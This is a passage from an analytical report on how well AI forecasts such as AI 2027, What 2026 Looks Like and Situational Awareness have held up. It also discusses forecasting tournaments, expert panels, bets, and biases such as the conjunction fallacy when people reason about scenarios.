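Six months after publication, the LessWrong post *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025) compared the scenario's predictions for August 2025 with events and concluded that the predicted results were "late by weeks, not months". At the end of September, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 82% on SWE-bench Verified, against a predicted 85%, and 62% on OSWorld, a test of basic computer tasks, against a predicted 65%. A few days later, an agent built on GPT-5 scored 70% on OSWorld.

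Commenters interpreted the same results very differently. If a five-month forecast comes true a month late, progress was about 83% as fast as predicted. One critic calculated that SWE-bench scores had risen 12 points in six months, against a forecast of 15 points in five, which is 33% slower. Using only the most recent four months, the critic found that progress was more than 60% slower than forecast.

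They also disagreed about what to count. The post credited Claude Opus 4.1 with 80% on SWE-bench in August, while Lifland and Kokotajlo credited it with 74.5%. The higher score probably came from letting the model make many attempts in parallel and submit the best one. The OSWorld scores came from a corrected version of the test created after the forecast. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 28% on the old version and 36% on the new one, while OpenAI's Operator fell from 38% to 31%. Even a forecast with an exact number and date can leave people disagreeing about whether AI was almost on time or far behind.

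A reader of the scenario has kept a public tracker of 53 predictions taken from it. In spring 2026 their statuses were:

| Status | Predictions |
|---|---|
| Confirmed | 14 |
| Ahead | 3 |
| On track | 10 |
| Behind | 4 |
| Emerging | 13 |
| Not yet testable | 9 |

The first three rows cover 27 of the 53 predictions, or 51%. That share rises to 61% if the untestable predictions are excluded, leaving 44, and to 87% if the "emerging" ones are excluded too, leaving 31. The bigger problem is that the list has no status for a prediction that turned out wrong, and the worst a prediction can get is "behind". The tracker's keeper also used the AI Futures Project's own gradings to help calibrate the statuses, so the tracker's broad agreement with those gradings is weak confirmation.

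In the tracker, most predictions about AI's abilities were running late, but several about security and politics had come true early.

Dan Schwarz's forecasting company noticed the same thing.

In its *AI 2027 Update* (2026), FutureSearch lists parallels between the story and the news but admits that "it's hard to evaluate a story for accuracy". After a year of events, FutureSearch moved its own date for superhuman coders from 2032 to 2031.

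Some of the parallels FutureSearch draws are closer than others. In the scenario, a model becomes a good hacker as a side effect of learning to code, and Anthropic reported much the same of Mythos Preview in April 2026. A looser parallel concerns the American government, which in the scenario works ever more closely with the leading company while officials sideline individual "AI safety sympathizers". In reality, the Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk because the company refused some of its terms, and a judge blocked the order. FutureSearch counts this as a match in political logic, but a more skeptical grader could call it a miss, since the government was trying to cut off a leading AI company. FutureSearch also noted how little had been heard from China, and took this as evidence against China having a major role.

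### Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario

Kokotajlo wrote an earlier scenario, *What 2026 Looks Like*, in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT was released. It covers each year from 2022 to 2026, and its reputation is one reason people took *AI 2027* seriously.

*Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025) scored 35 predictions from its first three years:

| Year | Correct | Partly correct or ambiguous | Wrong |
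|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| 2023 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| 2024 | 7 | 4 | 5 |
| Total | 19 | 9 | 7 |

The share of wrong predictions rose from about a tenth in the first two years to nearly a third in 2024. One of the most impressive correct predictions was an estimate of the computing power used for the largest training run of 2024. The worst errors were predictions that the hype would fade in 2024 and that the chip shortage would end as new factories opened.

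The grader also rated each prediction's difficulty from 1, for something already generally known, to 5, for something with no trend to extrapolate. These ratings, which the gradings of *AI 2027* lack, are useful because they stop easy predictions from counting as much as hard ones. Every wrong prediction had a difficulty of at least 3. But the whole exercise took about an hour and relied mostly on intuition, and the grader changed several scores after showing them to Lifland.

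Kokotajlo reviewed the scenario in an interview with Collier (2026), *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*. He had foreseen that companies would stop relying on ever bigger models and would let them work longer before answering, in groups of cooperating agents. He had also predicted useful AI assistants in 2026 and American restrictions on chip sales to China, though he expected the restrictions two years later than they came. He thought he had been somewhat lucky to get the years right.

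His largest miss was AI propaganda, which in the story divides the internet into separate ideological zones. He told Collier that he was probably wrong, but that the propaganda might be as widespread as he had predicted without anyone noticing, or might be negligible. Five years after making the prediction, he couldn't tell which was true, so it was too vague to grade. He said much the same about his predictions for chip factories, which he called "insufficiently quantitative to really judge".

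This is still a very good record for 2021, when few people were thinking about these things. Kokotajlo recalls that acquaintances at OpenAI and Anthropic thought at the time that the scenario was about right, so he may have been reporting an informed consensus that the public had not heard. There is also a selection effect, because people go back to grade an obscure blog post mainly when it looks prescient, and nobody has counted the scenarios from 2021 that went wrong.

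His success is only partial evidence for *AI 2027*. He pointed out to Collier that the newer scenario covers fewer years but more technological changes, including an intelligence explosion, and so should be harder to get right.

### Scorecards for *Situational Awareness*

At least three people have graded *Situational Awareness*, a long essay that former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner published in June 2024. It argues from trends in computing power, efficiency and investment that AI could do the work of an AI researcher by 2027.

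An audit after one year checked Aschenbrenner's trends. He expected the computing power used for training to grow about threefold a year, and better algorithms to contribute an equal gain. The audit found this roughly right, with wide uncertainty. Spending, chip production and electricity use were on schedule, but the largest training clusters had 100,000 to 150,000 chips instead of the 300,000 his trend implied.

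A review in March 2026, carried out mostly by an AI model, called revenue the essay's clearest miss. Aschenbrenner had expected $100 billion a year by mid-2026, and the most generous count at the time was $60 billion. One reader objected that this was not a bad error, especially as it was not yet April. According to *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026), OpenAI and Anthropic together had passed $100 billion by July. The forecast was almost exactly right if it referred to combined revenue, but still too high if it referred to a single company. When revenue is growing several-fold a year, grading a forecast a few months before its deadline can reverse the result.

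A third scorecard, from mid-2026, listed three of the essay's claims as on track, one as wrong, two as open and two as too early to grade. The wrong one was that freely downloadable models would fade, leaving the United States with a lasting lead. Chinese developers had stayed within three to six months of the best closed models. A reader replied that those models were still too far behind to make an arms race less urgent. The grader agreed that "fade" and "no lasting lead" were separate claims, and had already written that a gap of more than about 18 months for two generations of models in a row would reopen the verdict, which gives people who disagree about the essay a shared way to settle the question.

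### Easy predictions and missing comparisons

A grade means little without knowing how hard the predictions were. Lifland and Kokotajlo wrote that a long passage in *AI 2027* on how companies train models to follow written rules was already true at publication and that "this was an easy one". They deserve credit for admitting it, but the passage still adds to the impression that most of the text came true. One of their readers raised the opposite problem, that the story's most important claims can't be graded at all because nobody can yet measure whether a model is truly aligned with its makers' wishes.

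Grading a scenario's numbers can also give a different result from grading its text. Another reader noticed that on AI Futures Project's graph, Agent-1, a model in the story, had an 80% time horizon of between a week and a month. No real model came close to that in 2025, yet the authors judged the passages about Agent-1 mostly correct.

The indicators also tend to move together, since more investment buys more computing power, which improves benchmark scores and brings in revenue. If 15 indicators have an average correlation of 0.5, they contain about as much information as two independent ones, so their average pace is less well supported than it appears.

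The simplest baseline is a forecast that nothing will change. On SWE-bench Verified, that forecast would have been 72% for mid-2025 and missed by 2.5 points, while *AI 2027* missed by 10.5. The scenario did better on revenue. OpenAI was earning about $10 billion a year in June 2025, so a no-change forecast for the end of the year would have been too low by at least half, while the scenario was too low by only a tenth. A forecast that extended recent trends would be harder to beat, but neither grading includes one.

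The closest thing to a proper comparison is a survey in which 413 people forecast AI progress in 2025, which Epoch AI analysed in *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*. Their median forecast for the SWE-bench score at the end of the year was 88%, which was also too high, though *AI 2027* predicted nearly that score half a year earlier. They underestimated the leading companies' combined revenue by a factor of about two, whereas *AI 2027* was close on OpenAI's revenue. About a third of them answered before OpenAI announced its o3 model in December 2024, so *AI 2027* was written with later information than they had.

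Some of the project's staff took part, and their scores are a better test of skill because everyone answered the same questions. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that Jonas Vollmer came 10th, Thomas Larsen 16th and Kokotajlo 41st. These are only the staff who agreed to be named, so the group may look more skilled than it was. The staff did worst on questions where they had expected AI to improve faster than it did.

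Todd compared a wider set of forecasts in October 2026 and found that nearly everyone except the heads of AI companies had expected slower progress than occurred. Superforecasters thought OpenAI and Anthropic would reach $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but the companies passed that figure by July. Even *AI 2027* projected only $38 billion for its leading company in September, when Anthropic was at about $65 billion. Todd ranks the scenario among the most accurate forecasts, but bases this largely on the authors' own figure of 70–90%. The scenario probably overestimated the pace of progress by less than most forecasters underestimated it, but nobody has yet scored both on the same questions by the same rule.

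One commenter on *Checking in on AI-2027* wished that somebody had published a slower scenario with its own numbers for the same benchmarks. Kokotajlo and colleagues had invited rival scenarios when they published *AI 2027*, and planned to give thousands of dollars in prizes for the best. A detailed rival would be the most useful baseline, because graders could judge which of the two scenarios was closer to events.

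### What would have counted as refutation

The method's third step allows for failure, since events may turn out to be going in a different direction. But Lifland and Kokotajlo did not say how different the direction would have to be, and the pace alone can hardly ever show such a failure. For example, the scenario dates China's national AI project to mid-2026, 15 months after publication. If the project has not happened by the end of 2027, its pace is at most 45%. If it still has not happened by the end of 2030, its pace is at most 22%. The pace keeps falling but never reaches zero, so a wrong prediction looks like a very late one.

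The authors can answer that their forecast included more than dates. Their medians were later than 2027, so a slower version of the scenario would still largely match what they expected. They also treat the grading as one source of evidence among several, and in August Kokotajlo moved his date by only a month because of it.

That answer works only if real events follow the story at a steady, slower pace. Rescaling changes every date by the same proportion, so it cannot change the order of events. If a company had an Automated Coder and its research barely sped up, the scenario would be wrong at any speed. The order has already changed in places. In the story, a company first keeps a dangerous model from the public in January 2027. At a pace of 75%, that would happen in August 2027, but Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview to about 40 organisations in April 2026, a pace of about 175%. Research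 uplift had scored 17% in February 2026, and in August it was still far behind the other indicators. The individual scores are so far apart that an average of 75% describes very few of them.

A grader could fix most of these problems by choosing the indicators and their weights in advance, and by setting a date after which a late event counts as wrong. One possible rule is to allow each event twice as long as the scenario did. China's national project would then count as a miss if it had not begun by October 2027, and the takeoff would count as a miss if it had not begun by October 2028.

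## Testing distant forecasts by nearer events

Nobody has a record of predicting correctly when AGI will arrive, because it can arrive only once. Skill at forecasting elections or next year's benchmark scores may not carry over to an event with no precedent. Sarma and colleagues count the shortage of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses and want more forecasting tournaments on milestones on the way to AGI.

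A nearer event can help test a distant forecast if people with different long-run views give the event different probabilities. Dividing its probability on one view by its probability on the other gives the likelihood ratio, which measures how strongly the event favours the first view. In early 2022, for example, Yudkowsky and Christiano published their chances that an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils, by 2025. Yudkowsky gave at least 16% and Christiano less than 8%, a ratio of about 2. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both won gold in the middle of 2025, as djbinder recalls in *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026). Someone who had thought the two forecasters equally likely to be right about AI should then have given Yudkowsky's view a probability of about 67%. If no AI had won gold, the ratio would have been 84 to 92, and the same person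 should have given his view 48%, slightly below the original 50%.

### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. The institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* describes two groups of participants, superforecasters and experts in fields such as AI and biology. The organisers wanted to know whether people with opposing views could persuade each other, and whether accuracy on short-range questions was associated with any particular view of the long run.

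The 169 participants answered 172 questions, 38 of which had resolved by the time the Forecasting Research Institute published *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. Both groups underestimated AI progress. The table shows the probabilities they had assigned to the actual results on three language-model benchmarks and at the olympiad.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts | Likelihood ratio |
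|---|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |

The four outcomes are far from independent, since all four happened because language models improved faster than people expected. If they were independent, their ratios would multiply to about 65, which would be strong evidence for the experts' view of AI. If they reflect a single surprise, the combined ratio is probably closer to 4 than to 65.

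The climate questions give another reason for caution. Experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 and superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Experts also expected machines to remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year and superforecasters expected 0.32 million, but the true figure was 0.01 million. The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters in both AI and climate technology, but were more accurate only about AI. Their better AI forecasts may therefore owe something to a general optimism about their own subjects.

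Across all the resolved questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. The institute attributes this partly to questions about unlikely events that did not happen and about quantities that change slowly. A tournament of mostly such questions rewards people for expecting little change, which may be the wrong habit for forecasting AGI.

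The AI experts also expected AGI sooner. They gave a 9% chance that Bostrom would affirm its existence by 2030, while superforecasters gave 1%. For 2050 the figures were 46% and 20.5%, though only five AI experts answered. Individual results don't show that people with earlier dates are better forecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute found correlations close to zero between participants' short-range accuracy and their estimates of various long-term risks. This is only a weak test, because most of those 38 questions had nothing to do with AI and the comparison was with risks instead of AGI dates. More of the questions resolve in 2030, including the one about Bostrom.

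### A panel that answers every month

The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) is a three-year survey of AI scientists, people in industry, policy researchers, economists, superforecasters and members of the public. Each month the institute asks them new questions, some about the next year and some about the next few decades. According to the institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, it asked them in mid-2026 when a major government would restrict the release of an AI model, and how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity. Because the same people answer both kinds of question, the institute will eventually be able to compare their near and distant forecasts.

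*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that about half the spread in forecasts came from disagreement between experts and about half from each expert's own uncertainty. Most of the forecasts were well below the predictions of AI company heads, and most of the panel's forecasts that can be checked so far have been too low. One example, in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, concerns LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of competitive programming problems. Todd, who sits on the panel, has compared several other forecasts with results.

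| Question | Forecast | Outcome so far |
|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench Pro score by the end of 2026 | 14% (median expert) | 33% for GPT-5.2, or 53% by Todd's count, at the end of 2025 |
| FrontierMath (very hard maths problems) score by the end of 2026 | 32% (Todd, higher than most) | 40% at the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| Longest 80% time horizon by the end of 2026 | 3.4 hours (median expert), 3.5 hours (median superforecaster) | 3.1 hours by 8 May 2026 |
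| Share of work tasks done with AI help by the end of 2025 | 4% (most panelists) | 5.7% |

The time-horizon forecast shows how quickly such questions can become outdated. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. By the time the survey closed on 11 May, METR had added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos, and the record had risen most of the way to the level experts expected at the end of the year.

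Todd gives two reasons for forecasting too little progress. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster trend that began in 2024 would last, so many of the forecasts fell halfway between that trend and the older one. Todd also misjudged the shape of benchmark curves, on which a rise from 2% to 4% is about as large a step as one from 10% to 20%. Todd had corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025 and forecast more accurately afterwards. This is the best argument for resolving near-term questions quickly, since a forecaster who had waited for AGI to check the forecasts would not have discovered either mistake in time to correct it.

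The largest miss was in mathematics. In 2025 the median LEAP expert gave a 60% chance that, by 2040, AI would solve or substantially help to solve a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven problems that each carry a million-dollar prize. Spread evenly over fifteen years, that is about 6% a year. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that in the summer of 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave a 5% chance that this would happen that year. AI then solved the Navier–Stokes problem in September, and on 20 November Levent Alpöge and Anthropic's Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis.

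Alexander calls AI an anomaly because forecasting methods that work in every other field seem to fail there, and forecasters have been too cautious every year. Some of the experts he spoke to did not think there was a problem. Their view is plausible, because even good forecasters can share one mistake about the trend, which may explain why they kept missing in the same direction. But several years is a long time to leave such a mistake uncorrected.

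All this has changed the panel's long-run views only a little. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered in both summer 2025 and spring 2026, the average rating of AI's impact by 2040 on Silver's ten-point scale rose from 7.86 to 8.06 for experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 for superforecasters. In spring, the median expert gave an 80% chance that AGI would exist before 2100 and, if it did, a 50% chance that it would arrive by 2050 and a 75% chance by 2065. The overall median therefore falls somewhere around 2057, when the conditional probability would reach 62.5% (62.5% of 80% is 50%). The Forecasting Research Institute headlined a median of 2050, which leaves out the 20% chance of no AGI this century.

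These AGI forecasts are about whether more than half of the panel will agree that AGI exists. Letting a panel decide avoids some arguments about definitions, but the results are easy to misreport. An earlier question asked panelists what share of the panel would eventually choose each of several scenarios as the best description of AI progress, and the Forecasting Research Institute at first described the answers as probabilities. If everyone is certain that 23% of the panel will choose "rapid progress", the average answer is 23%, even though nobody expects a majority to choose it. The institute corrected its report and *Introducing LEAP* after readers complained, and titotal published an explanation of the error.

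### The AI Digest surveys

The website AI Digest runs a yearly survey in which anyone can forecast AI progress over the next twelve months. The people who answered for 2025 were mostly early in their careers and expected a lot from AI. Half of them thought that machines would outperform people at every task by 2030, and three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that this would turn out extremely badly. Epoch AI compared their median forecasts with the results:

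| Question for the end of 2025 | Value when the survey opened | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (1 is the level of a human expert) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55% | 88% | 81% |
| Cybench (hacking competition tasks) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
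| Americans naming technology as the country's biggest problem | About 0.4% | 2% | About 0.6% |

These forecasts were good, especially on FrontierMath, where the score rose twentyfold. The forecasters expected too much only on SWE-bench Verified. Many reasoned that scores rise quickly towards 90% once they begin to climb, and Epoch AI found no convincing reason why this hadn't happened. Various models had together solved 87% of the problems, so the test itself did not limit scores to 81%.

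The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its official ratings of how dangerous its models were. Forecasters put the chance of an increase at 60% for hacking, 65% for acting autonomously and 30% for helping to make biological and similar weapons. All three ratings went up. Nobody could score the fourth question, on persuasion, because OpenAI dropped that category in April.

People who expected human-level machines by 2030 gave higher benchmark forecasts than the rest, so the results could have favoured one group. The two groups were about equally accurate. Those with later dates did slightly better, but the difference could easily be chance. Some long-run disagreements would remain whatever the benchmark results. Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, expects AGI to take decades mainly because he thinks benchmarks are a poor guide to it, and he disagrees with Lifland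 more about that than about the scores. Revenue is closer to what they disagree about because it depends on whether customers find AI useful, and even these very optimistic forecasters greatly underestimated it.

The survey for 2026 closed on 25 January, according to AI Futures Project, and the organisers cannot score it until the year is over.

### Looking for an event that would change minds

All these questions were chosen because they were interesting or easy to score. It should be possible to find better ones by asking people who disagree what would change their minds. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues tried this with 22 people, using a method they call adversarial collaboration. The "concerned" group, all experts in relevant fields, gave a 20% chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The "skeptical" group, mainly superforecasters,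 gave 0.12%. Together the groups looked for cruxes, which are questions that would resolve by 2030 and whose answers they expected to shift their estimates the most.

An invented example shows why this is hard. Suppose both groups agree that some warning sign has a 60% chance of appearing by 2030 if a catastrophe is coming, and a 15% chance if not. The likelihood ratio is 4, so if the sign appears, each group should multiply its odds of catastrophe by four. If it doesn't appear, the ratio is 40% to 85%, so the odds fall by about half.

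| | Before | If the sign appears | If it does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned group | 20% | 50% | 10.5% |
| Skeptical group | 0.12% | 0.48% | 0.06% |
| Gap in percentage points | 19.9 | 49.5 | 10.5 |

The same sign raises one group's probability of catastrophe by thirty percentage points and the other's by about a third of a point, so the groups end up further apart even though they agree completely on how strong the evidence is. Raising the sceptics to 20% would take a sign with a likelihood ratio of about 208. Such a sign would have to be nearly certain to appear before a catastrophe and have less than a 0.5% chance of appearing otherwise, and few events in the next several years are like that.

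In the actual study, neither group moved much towards the other. By their own estimates, one of the best cruxes they found would close only about 5% of the gap, roughly one percentage point out of twenty. Unlike the groups in the example, real groups may also disagree about the ratio. If an AI fails a safety test, one side may see a warning and the other proof that the tests work.

Question trees are a more systematic way to search. The forecaster starts with the distant event, asks which earlier events would make it more or less likely, and gives a probability for each branch. A good question needs both a high likelihood ratio and a real chance of either answer. In the example above, the concerned group gives the sign a 24% chance of appearing and should expect its forecast to change by about 14 percentage points on average. If the sign were a hundred times rarer in both cases, the ratio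 would still be 4, but the expected change would be only 0.14 points.

Researchers tested the method by interviewing 21 AI experts and three superforecasters, which produced 75 questions. Eight superforecasters then estimated how much the answers would change their forecasts of human extinction from AI by 2100. The average question resolving in 2030 was nine times as informative as popular AI questions from two forecasting sites. However, this result reflects how much the eight superforecasters expected to change their forecasts, and they may react differently once they know the answers.

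Filling in a large tree takes people a very long time, so AI forecasters would be useful. Alexander reports that they now match or beat the best humans on ordinary questions. But trees consist of conditional questions, and AI forecasters were significantly worse at those when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year ago. The experts Alexander spoke to thought AI was still behind top superforecasters on conditional questions.

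### Indicators for the end of 2026

A forecaster can also state in advance what values some indicators should reach by a given date. Sarma and colleagues similarly recommend that governments agree on triggers for reconsidering their plans. One of their examples is an AI that completes several-week software projects on its own, which would cast doubt on later timelines.

The *AI 2027* team has named four values to look for at the end of 2026. With less than a month left, the latest figures are mixed:

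| Indicator | Value for the end of 2026 | Latest figure |
|---|---|---|
| AI's speed-up of software research | 1.9x | Probably 2–2.4x at Anthropic in October, if METR is right |
| Leading company's annualised revenue | $55 billion | About $65 billion (Anthropic, September) |
| Leading company's valuation | $2.5 trillion | Slightly over $1 trillion on private markets in the spring |
| Time horizon | About three work-weeks | 3.1 hours at 80% success in May |

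Revenue passed its threshold more than three months before the deadline. Applying the first step of Cotra's calculation to the 1.7x overall speed-up that METR's evidence implies gives a research figure of about 2x if software used to supply two-thirds of all progress, and 2.4x if it supplied half. But at the low end of METR's range, the same calculation gives less than 1.5x, so the research indicator may not have been met.

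The time horizon is much further behind. Three work-weeks is 120 hours, which is more than five doublings above the figure for May. To reach that by the end of the year, the horizon would have had to double about every six or seven weeks. METR's tasks are also too short to confirm a 120-hour horizon, even if an AI had one.

The team's own gradings suggest some shortfall. At 75% of the scenario's pace, the end of December 2026 corresponds to late July 2026 in the story. An indicator is stronger evidence about the date of AGI the less likely it would be if AGI were still decades away. Even then, a company could well earn $65 billion a year by selling a good tool to many programmers. AI doubling the speed of software research would be harder to explain, so it should change people's forecasts more, but it is also the hardest of the four indicators for outsiders to check.

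### Bets

In June 2022 Alexander bet a reader called Vitor $100 that image generators would learn to follow complicated instructions within three years. The terms listed five prompts, including one for an astronaut holding a fox that is wearing lipstick. A model would draw ten pictures for each prompt, and Alexander would win if at least one picture was right in every detail for three of the five prompts. Three months later he announced that he had won, using pictures from Google's Imagen. Even though the exact prompts had been written down, readers disputed whether the pictures matched them, and he withdrew the claim. In July 2025 he declared victory again, using pictures from an OpenAI model.

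A larger bet runs until the end of 2027. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of AI companies' claims, and Miles Brundage, who used to work on policy at OpenAI, agreed on ten tasks. They include following the plot of a new film, writing 10,000 lines of code without bugs, and writing a book good enough for a Pulitzer Prize. If AI can do at least eight by then, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice. If not, Brundage gives $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice. A panel of judges will decide.

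If both men care only about the money, Brundage's decision to risk $20,000 to win $2,000 makes sense only if he thinks AI has at least a 91% chance of success. The bet makes sense for Marcus if he thinks AI has at least a 9% chance of failure, so he could accept it while still expecting AI to succeed.

A bet has some advantages over a stated probability, because the loser pays and each side has a reason to look for loopholes in the wording before signing. But the odds are only a rough guide to beliefs. Both men get publicity, and the money goes to charity, so Brundage might accept slightly bad odds for the sake of the argument.

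Bets on AGI itself have a further difficulty, because the value of the winnings may depend on the result. Someone who expects AGI to make everyone rich, or to kill everyone, has little use for $1,000 paid only when AGI arrives, so they could refuse good odds and still be sincere. A bet on what AI will do next year mostly avoids this problem, but the two sides then have to agree on how strong the result is as evidence about AGI.

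## Whether scenarios that cannot be scored are worth writing

Some forecasts will never be scored. The writers of *AI 2027* gave no probabilities for most of its events, and nobody can yet measure some of the things it describes, such as what an AI really wants. Whether a story like that is worth writing depends on how people use it:

| Use | What the writer claims | What would count against it |
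|---|---|---|
| Prediction | Events will go roughly like this | Events go differently |
| Sample | This is one of many futures that could happen | The writer's scenarios, taken together, miss what happens |
| Planning exercise | A good plan should cope with this | People plan no better after the exercise |

*AI 2027* has served all three purposes. Its writers said they were aiming for accuracy, but Kokotajlo told the journalist Jasmine Sun in *forecasts vs. fiction* (2025) that it was only one path through "a branching tree of possibilities". The group now also recommends using scenarios to test policies. Much of the argument about *AI 2027* arises because critics attack it as a prediction while its defenders treat it as a sample or an exercise.

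The text makes this worse because it states everything in the same tone. In the story, JD Vance wins the 2028 presidential election. Kokotajlo told Sun that the team had asked people in Washington, found that nobody knew, and gone with a best guess. He told readers not to read much into it. The team does believe that automated coding will greatly speed up AI research, and has built models to support that claim, but someone who read only the story could not tell that the team takes it more seriously than the election result.

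### The objection to one vivid path

In *The “AI 2027” Scenario*, Marcus calls AI 2027 effective as a thriller but unconvincing as a forecast. He complains that the writers describe one path and give no odds for any other. Each AI in the story is more impressive than the last, but he finds almost no explanation of how anyone builds them. When the engineering gets difficult, the story moves to politics, and readers learn about one new model partly through a briefing for the president.

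He also calculates that if the story needs eight independent events to happen, each with a 5% chance, the chance of all eight is 0.05⁸, or about one in 26 billion.

That result depends almost entirely on the 5%. If each step had an 80% chance once the earlier ones had happened, the whole story would have a 17% chance, and at 50% per step it would have a 0.4% chance. The steps are also not independent, since an AI that can automate coding makes automated research more likely. Someone worried about losing control of AI needs the total probability of all the paths that end that way. A thousand separate paths with a 0.02% chance each would add up to 20%.

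Kokotajlo agrees that the chance of exactly this story is extremely small, so he and Marcus mainly disagree about whether that matters. Marcus has a stronger argument when he says that the writers should have put probabilities on the main steps. They did this for the date of the superhuman coder, in an appendix that Marcus calls thoughtful, but they published much less about the politics, which much of the plot depends on.

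Marcus's own expectations have had mixed results. He doubted that AI would be great at helping with AI research by the end of 2025, and AI's contribution that year fell far short of what the scenario described. But he thought such systems would probably remain error-prone demonstrations for years, which is hard to reconcile with METR's finding in November 2026 that AI was probably the main cause of Anthropic's faster progress.

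The physicist titotal made a narrower complaint. He accepted both rough models and speculative stories, but he objected to combining the two and promoting the result to a mass audience, some of whom then made life decisions based on it. Jessica Dai and Saffron Huang, two other critics Sun cites, argue that the writers' credentials make disaster seem inevitable and hide how much people can still do about it.

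Some readers misunderstood the forecast. A commenter on AI Futures Project wrote that Kokotajlo had given the world a year or two. Kokotajlo called this uncharitable, because the team had published distributions with medians later than 2027. The commenter replied that many others had read it the same way, and suggested putting a tracker of the current forecast on the front page. This would be an easy improvement, whatever one thinks of the scenario.

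### Experiments on detail and probability

Marcus compares readers of *AI 2027* to people who answered a question by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman about Linda, an outspoken former student activist. Most people judge her more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller, which cannot be true because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller.

Tversky and Kahneman also tested this mistake, the conjunction fallacy, on forecasts. In April 1982 they asked 245 Canadian students about events in 1983. In July they asked 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts. Each person saw either an outcome alone or the same outcome with a possible cause, and chose its probability from nine options, ranging from "less than 0.01%" to "50% or more". The averages below are geometric means.

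| Respondents | Outcome | Outcome alone | Added cause | Cause and outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | A North American flood drowns over 1,000 people | 2.2% | A Californian earthquake | 3.1% |
| Forecasters | The United States and Soviet Union suspend diplomatic relations | 0.14% | Russia invades Poland | 0.47% |
| Forecasters | American oil consumption falls by 30% | 0.22% | Oil prices rise dramatically | 0.36% |

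The professionals thought an invasion followed by a diplomatic break was more than three times as likely as a diplomatic break for any reason. They made this error despite their experience with forecasting and, in many cases, with scenarios.

Some psychologists think the Linda result is partly about language, because people who see both options may take "bank teller" to mean "bank teller who is not a feminist". That explanation works less well here, since nobody saw both versions. The two averages are inconsistent, but the design doesn't show which one is mistaken. Forecasters who saw only the outcome may have given too low a figure because they didn't think of Poland, in which case the story corrected an oversight. Neither event happened in 1983, but that is almost no help in judging probabilities below 1%.

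Philip Tetlock's research on political experts is more damaging, because it shows that imagining scenarios made their forecasts less accurate. According to a summary on Econlib (2006), Tetlock asked experts to imagine many ways in which Canada might break up and many possible futures for the Japanese economy. Their probabilities added up to about 100% before the exercise, but afterwards the average expert's probabilities for Canada added up to 158%. Someone betting at those odds would pay $1.58 for bets guaranteed to return exactly $1.

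The exercise also made the experts less accurate, because they raised their probabilities for events that did not happen. Open-minded specialists in the subject were the worst affected. Experts committed to one big theory did better, since they dismissed the odd stories without much thought.

Scaling the numbers back to 100% would not necessarily correct the distortion. Suppose an expert starts with an 80% chance that Canada stays together and 5% for each of four kinds of break-up. After imagining all four in detail, she gives 78% to staying together and 20% to each break-up, which adds up to 158%. Dividing everything by 1.58 leaves a 51% chance of a break-up, up from 20%. She raised the probability of each break-up because she had pictured it, and she had not pictured Canada staying together in the same way.

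When people publish several AI scenarios to show how uncertain they are, readers may give too much weight to each vivid ending and too little to futures that nobody has written about.

Asking the question differently can reduce this error. In another question, Tversky and Kahneman asked students what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one. 65% of the students gave a higher figure for the second group, though it is part of the first. The error rate fell to 31% when students first estimated how many of the men were over 55, and to 25% when the question was about 100 men instead of percentages. With both changes it was 11%. A scenario writer could similarly ask readers to picture 100 possible futures and estimate in how many China steals a leading model, and in how many of those the theft starts a race.

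Training can help too. In *Better forecasting*, Collins describes how volunteers in a large geopolitical forecasting tournament received less than an hour of instruction a year, in either probability or scenario development. He calls this a rare case in which teaching people about their biases improved their judgement. In the scenario lessons, volunteers learned to consider best and worst cases, but also that the probabilities of all the options must add up to 100%. Tetlock's experts had evidently lost track of that rule, so the harm may come less from imagining futures than from failing to check that their probabilities add up.

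### What writers learn from a scenario

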